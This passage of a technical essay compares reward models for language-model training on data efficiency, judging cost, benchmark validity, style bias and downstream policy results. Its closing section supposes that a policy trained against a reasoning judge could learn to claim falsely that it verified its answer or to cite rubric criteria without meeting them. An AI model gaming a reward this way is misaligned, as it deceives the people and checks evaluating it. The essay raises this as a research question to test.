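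The scalar model does better by all three methods. Its lead is largest on PPE, and most of that lead comes from questions with checkable answers, where it scored 75.1 and Mix-GRM about 64. This is surprising, because written reasoning should help most on such questions. Mix-GRM began from the base version of Qwen3-8B, while the Skywork model appears to have begun from the post-trained version.

Mix-GRM still did well for a model trained on 30,000 pairs. The newer Skywork model used more than 800 times as many pairs, almost ten doublings, and led by an estimated 4.5 points. Changing the backbone had a larger effect. With the same 26 million pairs, the Skywork team's Llama-3.1-8B model averaged 85.8 on their seven benchmarks, while their Qwen3-8B model averaged 79.3.

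Gemini-3-Flash, a prompted model, scored higher still, averaging 87.2 in Zhang and colleagues' table. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 86.4, and the table lists no training data for either model. Gemini-3-Flash can judge answers because of an enormous amount of earlier training, which may well have included human preferences. Comparing only sample counts would leave out that training and make the model look infinitely data-efficient.

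### A full count

A useful comparison would list everything that went into each model. Some entries for these three are estimates from the published settings.

| | Mix-GRM | FARE-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline count | 9,000, or 30,000 with reinforcement learning | 2.5 million | 26 million |
| Human labels | 14,876 pairs from HelpSteer3, plus any in its other sources | An unstated share of the 1.4 million existing samples | Roughly 100,000 new checks, at most 500,000 verified pairs |
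| Teacher text | About 5.8 million tokens of finished traces, plus drafts | One round of evaluations by a 32-billion-parameter model | Repeated votes by several language models |
| Discarded candidates | No traces filtered out for wrong verdicts | Three of every four evaluations, or all four if none was correct | 14 million of 40 million pairs |
| Rollouts (the model's own attempts) | About 102,000 | About 10 million | None |
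| Epochs | 2 in fine-tuning, less than 1 in reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 in early experiments |
| Backbone | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base, with a short preparatory stage | Qwen3-8B |
| Tokens written per judgement | About 731 | A short explanation, or only a verdict | None |

The row for human labels is the most relevant to whether reasoning can replace preference data. In Mix-GRM's first stage, DeepSeek-V3 generated its traces without the preference labels, and the researchers didn't use the labels to filter those traces. The labels therefore seem to have had no direct influence on the model that scored 75.1, which learned from 9,000 pairs of answers and DeepSeek-V3's judgments of them.

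That result suggests that a developer with a good teacher can build a decent judge without collecting any preference labels. But it also means the first stage doesn't show how much reasoning adds to the value of each label. That question arises only in the second stage, where the labels determine the rewards.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3, also wrote more than the finished traces. Including drafts and intermediate steps, it produced four or five pieces of text for each example. If each piece were about as long as the finished trace, it would have written roughly 25 million tokens in total.

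Mix-GRM also generated evaluations as rollouts during reinforcement learning. Eight attempts at each of roughly 12,800 pairs produced about 102,000 evaluations, or about 74 million tokens at the reported average length. FARE-8B generated about 10 million evaluations, nearly 100 times as many. Mix-GRM's training was therefore much smaller than FARE-8B's by this measure too, although not by a factor of 278.

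A headline count can also leave out earlier training stages. Yang and colleagues' 2,500 selected pairs, for example, followed fine-tuning on 100,000 reasoning traces. No count includes the backbone's pretraining, which runs to trillions of tokens. Leaving it out makes a comparison misleading unless the models share a backbone.

### The cost of each judgement

A generative reward model is trained once but writes its reasoning again for every judgement. Zhang and colleagues used Mix-GRM to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of 50,000 prompts by comparing every pair. Five answers make ten pairs, so the job required 500,000 judgements and about 365 million tokens, more than three times the estimated 100 million tokens that the teacher and Mix-GRM wrote during training. A scalar model would have scored each answer once, producing 250,000 scores and no text.

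Suppose better reasoning lets a team collect 30,000 labels instead of 75,000, a data-equivalence ratio of 2.5. At $0.40 per label, about the middle of the range that Skywork paid, the team saves $18,000. If a million tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model cost $0.20 (a hypothetical price), one judgement costs about $0.00015. The job above would then cost about $73, and the saving on labels would pay for roughly 120 million judgements.

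On these assumptions, even a modest saving in data justifies paying for the extra tokens in most projects. Delay could be a bigger problem than price, because a language model generates tokens one at a time and reinforcement learning has to wait for the scores.

FARE-8B can give its verdict without an explanation, which takes less compute. Xu and colleagues used it this way to choose among candidate answers. Its accuracy on the pairwise benchmarks also rose, so a fair comparison with Mix-GRM should include this version. A model that writes 731 tokens per judgement is less efficient in use than an equally accurate one that writes only a few.

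### A fair protocol

A direct experiment could answer the question without any anchors or recalculated scores. It would need to hold fixed most of what differs between Mix-GRM and its rivals:

1. Choose one backbone and one pool of labelled pairs. Draw samples of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 pairs, with each sample containing the smaller ones.
2. At each size, train a scalar model, a model that gives only verdicts, a model with ordinary traces and a model with the new kind of trace. Use the same teacher for both kinds of trace and let it do the same amount of work on each pair.
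3. Score the backbone when it is only prompted to judge, with thinking on and off.
4. Repeat each training run at least three times, with different random seeds and different samples from the pool.
5. Score every model with the same prompts, metrics and benchmark versions, and publish its verdict on each test item.

Publishing individual verdicts takes little effort and would have prevented much of the confusion over the older Skywork model. Anyone could then recompute an average with different weights or without a section.

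The learning curves would give the data-equivalence ratio without a slope taken from other studies. Suppose a model trained on ordinary traces scores 70 with 4,000 pairs, 72 with 16,000 and 73 with 64,000, while one trained on the new traces scores 72.5 with 4,000. The ordinary curve reaches 72.5 at about 32,000 pairs, halfway between the last two sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio is 32,000 to 4,000, or 8. If the new method scores higher than any point on the ordinary curve, the experiment gives only a minimum for the ratio, and an exact value found by extending the curve beyond the data would be a guess.

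Repeated runs matter more when the curve is flat. Skywork's three comparable training sets produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 points between runs. With a single run of each method, random variation could change the measured difference by about a point in either direction. An error of that size changes the ratio by a factor of 2 if the slope is 1 point per doubling, and by a factor of about 8 if it is 0.32, the slope implied by treating FARE-8B as part of Mix-GRM's baseline curve. Running each method three times reduces these factors to about 1.5 and 3.4.

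Training a verdict-only model on the teacher's verdicts instead of the original labels would help separate the effect of the teacher's knowledge from that of its reasoning. If this model did as well as the ones trained on full traces, the benefit would come from the teacher's verdicts, and the written reasoning would have added little.

One set of results should give every method the same number of preference labels and let compute vary, which shows how far reasoning can replace labelling. A second set should give every method the same total compute for teacher text, training and use. The scalar model could use its share for a larger backbone, a voting ensemble, or more training pairs if labels are available. The compute needed for reasoning grows with use, so the second set should cover several workloads, such as 100,000, 10 million and 1 billion judgements, because the best method may well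 differ between the smallest and the largest.

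## Whether equal benchmark scores mean equally good reward models

A benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the better answer from a small fixed set. Developers use reward models to choose among many new answers, label training data, and score a policy (the language model being trained) as its answers change. A reward model trained on a few thousand examples could match the benchmark score of one trained on far more data and still be better or worse at these other tasks.

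### The same average from different strengths

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI combined the votes of the language models that had helped label their data, and this panel averaged 86.0 on their seven benchmarks. Their best 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the 26 million curated pairs averaged almost the same, 85.8. But the panel led by 6.2 points on PPE Correctness and 7.8 on JudgeBench, while the scalar model led by 3.8 on both RM-Bench and RMB. A developer training a model in mathematics should probably prefer the panel, if the cost is acceptable, and one training a chatbot should probably prefer the scalar model.

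JudgeBench also allows a comparison with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which users can set to think for a shorter or longer time:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Skywork model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 81.9 |
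| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |

More thinking raised o3-mini's score by about 20 points on reasoning questions and 17 on coding, but by less than 5 on knowledge. One would expect this if a judge can work out whether a program runs but not a fact it never learned.

The overall gap of 6.2 points depends largely on giving each section equal weight in the average. The percentages are consistent with sections of 154, 98, 56 and 42 questions. If every question counts equally, o3-mini at high effort gets 80.9% and the Skywork model 78.6%, a difference of eight questions. The Skywork model leads in mathematics by one question.

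Its 14-question lead on knowledge is probably not due to chance, but it may not reflect greater knowledge. Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 62.3 on the same section, level with o3-mini at medium effort. Such a small model probably doesn't know as many facts. It may have learned to recognise signs of a wrong answer, such as an argument that changes direction halfway through. The scoring may also be harsher on o3-mini. According to Xu and colleagues, JudgeBench requires a judge to pick the better answer in both orders, so guessing gives 25%. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it and guessing gives 50%.

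### When style favours the worse answer

RM-Bench helps show why a model picks the right answer, because style favours the better answer in its easy setting and the worse one in its hard setting. If a model scores 90% on easy pairs and 50% on hard ones, then for at least 40% of pairs it picks the better answer only when style favours it, so those correct easy verdicts depended on style.

| Model | Backbone | Easy | Normal | Hard |
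|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, scalar | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| INF-ORM, scalar | Llama-3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| New Skywork model, scalar | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| New Skywork model, scalar | Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| CDRRM, frozen judge with rubrics | Qwen3-8B | 90.4 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| CDRRM, trained judge with rubrics | Qwen3-8B | 90.0 | 86.3 | 81.0 |

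(The older Skywork model's easy score is the doubtful figure discussed in the previous section, but its hard score is close to the one in the CDRRM paper.)

Better data and written criteria both reduce the bias. With the same Llama backbone, Skywork's new data raised the hard score by 37 points. Adding the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised it further, to 93.5, which suggests that many of the original labels had rewarded style.

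On easy and normal pairs, the two Qwen3-8B models (the scalar model trained on 26 million pairs and the frozen judge with rubrics) score within 1.5 points of each other. On hard pairs, the judge leads by 11 points. With nearly 4,000 hard pairs, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who had seen only the normal scores would have thought the models were equivalent.

The 3,000 examples used to train CDRRM's rubric generator may not explain CDRRM's RM-Bench score, since untrained Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on had a slightly higher average. The comparison also favours judges that see both answers at once. A rubric can name the fact on which two answers differ, whereas a scalar model has to detect an error in one answer without seeing the other. Even so, written reasoning seems to provide resistance to style with little preference data, while Skywork's 26 million pairs provided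 it fully for one backbone but only partly for another.

The CDRRM paper (Liu et al.) also treats the hard score as evidence of resistance to position bias, a preference for an answer based on whether it comes first or second. That goes too far, because the hard setting changes the style of the answers but not their order.

### Right verdicts with doubtful reasons

A generative reward model's reasons are at least visible, so people can check whether they match the reasons a careful rater would give. This match is sometimes called rationale consistency. Neither accuracy nor a reward that depends only on the verdict measures it.

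CDRRM's showcase has this problem. For the executive summary that broke off mid-sentence, the generated rubric had two rules. One required a complete answer, which is a good reason to reject that summary. The other prohibited headings and bullet points that the user had not requested. The user had asked only for an executive summary, and many executive summaries have headings. The second rule would have counted against the summary even if it had been complete, perhaps wrongly. Because the verdict was right, an accuracy score doesn't show that one of the rules behind it was doubtful.

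Structured traces would make such errors easier to count. In Mix-GRM's traces, each principle has its own judgement and sub-verdict, which a rater could mark as sound or unsound. Two models with 80% accuracy might have sound reasons for 75% and 50% of their verdicts. The second would be riskier for training a policy, because the policy would learn whatever the verdicts reward. Sound written reasons wouldn't remove this risk entirely, since the written trace may not be what determined the verdict.

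### From pairs to the best of ten

Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can perform very differently in best-of-N selection, which requires scoring the correct answer above every wrong one. Suppose each prompt has one correct answer and nine wrong ones, and both models rank the correct answer above a wrong one in 90% of comparisons across all prompts. If the first model's errors all fall on a tenth of the prompts, it picks the correct answer for the other 90%. If the second model makes exactly one error on each of 90% of the prompts, it picks a wrong answer for all of those and succeeds on only 10%.

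Real models are less extreme, but results on RMB include a small example. The Skywork team's figures imply nearly equal scores on ordinary pairs for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, a generative model (80.1), and the team's own 0.6-billion-parameter scalar model (80.2). On RMB's best-of-N questions, the scalar model leads by 68.8 to 65.9. One possible reason is that a scalar model always ranks answers consistently, while a model that compares two answers at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

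Zhang and colleagues tested Mix-GRM by having it choose among ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it chose a correct answer 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1 and 35.2% for FARE-8B. It also did best on another mathematics test and two programming tests. The 8-point lead over FARE-8B is large enough to take seriously, because even if the test used only 500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and less if the two models tended to fail on the same problems.

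This result supports the claim that reasoning matters in use, but there are two reasons to be cautious about how much. First, Xu and colleagues ran FARE-8B on the same kind of test, with the same answer-writing model, and had it give its verdict without an explanation. They report that it roughly matched 70-billion-parameter judges in mathematics. Second, FARE-8B's pairwise accuracy rose without explanations, so 35.2% may not be its best score.

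The other reason is that the two models approach mathematics problems differently. Mix-GRM has learned to solve the problem before it judges the candidate answers. Xu and colleagues avoided training FARE to write its own reference answers, because a wrong reference can ruin the judgement and because solving a problem is harder than checking a solution. A judge that can solve the problem only has to look for the candidate that matches its own answer. This is a good way to choose, but it depends on the backbone's mathematical ability and probably helps much less with requests that have no single answer.

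The Skywork team plotted the scalar models' accuracy on five PPE tasks as the number of candidate answers grew. Every new Skywork model kept improving on every task, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This matters because a flawed reward model often gets worse when it has more answers to choose from, since a larger pool is more likely to contain one that it wrongly scores highly. But PPE supplies only 32 answers per prompt. Choosing the best of 32 corresponds to a divergence of about 2.5 in the units used for the theoretical ceiling, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than that.

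### Policies trained on the verdicts

In the labelling job from the previous section, Zhang and colleagues had five generative reward models each pick the best and worst of five GPT-4o mini answers to each of 50,000 prompts. They then used direct preference optimization to train a separate policy, built on Llama-3-8B, on each model's picks.

| Reward model | Benchmark average | Instruction following | Mathematics |
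|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy only) | – | 5.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 65.2 | 11.1 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1-7B (Instruct) | 70.1 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| RubricRM-8B | 74.7 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| FARE-8B | 75.9 | 12.0 | 45.8 |
| Mix-GRM | 75.1 or 79.4 | 12.1 | 46.4 |

The difference between 12.1 and 12.0 is within sampling error. Each score averages two tests with several hundred prompts each, so its standard error is roughly a point, and FARE-8B was slightly ahead on one of the tests. The 0.6-point gap in mathematics is not much stronger evidence. Most of it comes from a 1.9-point lead on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, which amounts to about 25 problems out of 1,319. A second training run could easily reverse that lead.

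Mix-GRM's policy did as well as that of a model trained on far more samples, but this tie is weak evidence that the two reward models are equally good. The test hardly distinguishes any of the reward models. DeepSeek-GRM-16B scored 10 to 14 points below Mix-GRM on the benchmarks, yet its policy ended up only about a point behind. In mathematics, GPT-4o mini may often have written five correct answers, which would leave the judge no useful choice to make.

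It is also not entirely clear which version of the model was tested, because the results are listed under "Mix-GRM" without a training stage. They are probably for the final version, which was trained on up to 30,000 pairs, and not the 9,000-example version in the headline comparison.

### Where benchmark scores predicted the policy

The Skywork team ran reinforcement learning against four scalar reward models, starting from two different policies. The policy scores are averages over four tests of open-ended conversation and instruction following:

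| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New Skywork, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New Skywork, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

RewardBench would have been a poor predictor of policy performance here. The older 8B model and the new 4B model are 0.3 points apart on it, but the Llama policies trained with them are 6.6 points apart. Ranking all four reward models by their average score over seven benchmarks gives the same order as ranking their policies. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is consistent with the Skywork team's comparison of 31 leading open reward models. In that comparison, higher RewardBench scores went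 with higher scores elsewhere overall, but gains from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably carry over to other benchmarks.

Reward models with nearly equal RewardBench scores can differ widely on other benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and the older 27B Skywork model share a backbone but were trained with different objectives. They score 94.4 and 94.3 on RewardBench, but average 60.1 and 67.4 on the other six benchmarks. On PPE's human preferences, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 52.3, barely better than guessing. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 also used the same base model or very similar training data, so their similar scores are not independent evidence that the benchmark works.

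The reinforcement learning results may overstate the new reward models' advantage over the older ones, because the team took the training prompts from their preference data pool. The new models had probably seen many of those prompts with labelled answers, and they might not have the same advantage on prompts from another source.

The older 8B model has the most puzzling results. Training against it lowered the Llama policy's score by 1.6 points and raised the Qwen policy's by 5.9. Its benchmark accuracy was the same in both cases, so either a reward model's usefulness depends partly on the policy, or the difference came from luck in a single run.

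### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Theory offers one reason for this. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in proportion to how far each answer's reward r lies above or below the average reward for its prompt, r̄. For a policy π, the direction of improvement is

∇J = E[ (r − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor that depends only on the policy. If the policy's answers all receive nearly the same reward, it learns slowly.

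Suppose a policy tends to give four answers. Listed from the worst answer to the best, one reward model's scores are 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and a second model's are 0, 1, 3 and 2. The first model ranks all six pairs correctly, and the second gets one wrong. But the second model's scores cover a range 100 times as wide, so its training signal can be far stronger, and the policy will quickly learn to avoid the two worst answers. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores.

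In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if its rewards vary too little, and that a reward model that works well for one policy can give another too little variation to learn from. Dividing rewards by their spread within each group of answers, as Group Relative Policy Optimization commonly does, removes the effect of a simple change of scale, but it can't help when the reward model gives every answer the same score.

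Tied scores are a particular risk for generative reward models that grade on a short scale. If a judge rates answers from 1 to 5 and gives all eight of a policy's attempts at a prompt a 4, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however accurate the ratings are. A scalar model would nearly always give the eight different scores, although some of the differences would be noise. A judge that compares pairs avoids many ties but needs several comparisons to produce a usable score.

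### Prompts the models may have seen

Reward models with equal scores can also differ in how much of the benchmark they saw in training. The Skywork team followed their original 13-word filter with a stricter check. They looked for shared runs as short as five words in the prompts and both answers, used a language model to set aside common phrases that matched by accident, and found no further contamination.

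This check is more careful than what most projects do, but the team ran it themselves, and matching words can't detect a paraphrased problem. It also doesn't address shared sources. PPE's human preferences come from Chatbot Arena, as do two of the public datasets the team tested for training. A model trained on Arena votes can reasonably be expected to predict other Arena votes, but its score is weaker evidence of how well it would predict the preferences of a hospital's staff or a bank's customers.

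With a small training set, most of the risk of test leakage comes from the backbone and the teacher. The 9,000 training examples are easy to check for overlap, but both models were trained on an enormous amount of public text. Zhang and colleagues chose an older model, Llama-3-8B, as their policy to limit leakage from the tests. Their judge, Mix-GRM, lacked this protection because it was built on Qwen3-8B-Base with traces from a 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, and MATH has been public since 2021. A judge that has memorized the solution to a problem will choose well among ten attempts at it. FARE-8B has the same backbone and so has presumably memorized the same solutions, but Mix-GRM writes out a solution first and may be better able to use them. Testing both judges on problems written after they were trained would show how much memorization contributed to the 8-point gap.

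### Reward models under pressure from a policy

The hardest test of a reward model is to train a policy against it for a long time, because training pushes the policy toward any answers that score well, including those that score well for bad reasons. The Mix-GRM experiment doesn't test this, because the reward model labels a fixed set of answers and the policy gets no feedback on the new answers it produces.

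Xu and colleagues used a generative judge, FARE, in a reinforcement learning loop to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from several subjects. FARE checked each answer against a known correct one. Training with FARE-20B raised the policy's average over six benchmarks from 34.3 to 45.2, which was 14.1% higher, in relative terms, than the average from checking answers by matching text. FARE-8B's average was 8.8% higher than text matching, which works out to about 43.1. Both also beat a verifier that other researchers had trained specifically for this dataset.

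So generative judges can be reliable enough for reinforcement learning, at least for 120 training steps. But a known answer makes judging much easier and leaves the policy less room to exploit the judge. If the correct answer is "14", the policy can't get a high reward just by sounding confident. A judge deciding which of two letters of apology is kinder has no comparable reference answer to check against.

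The Skywork experiments cover open-ended requests but include only scalar models, and the CDRRM paper leaves training a policy with its rubrics to future work. None of these projects trained the same policy against a scalar model and a generative model of equal accuracy, so their results don't show which holds up better in policy training.

A reasoning judge might be harder or easier for a policy to exploit than a scalar model with the same benchmark score. A scalar model can give an absurdly high score to an unusual answer, while a pairwise judge can at most declare that answer the winner, which limits what a policy gains from any single flaw. A judge that checks facts or solves the problem should also be harder to fool with formatting, as the RM-Bench results suggest. But a judge that reasons in words can be persuaded by what an answer says about itself. A policy might learn to claim falsely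 that it has verified its answer, or to mention a rubric's criteria by name without meeting them. Researchers could test this by matching the two kinds of model on accuracy, training the same policy against each, and having people rate the answers at several points as the policy moves away from where it started.
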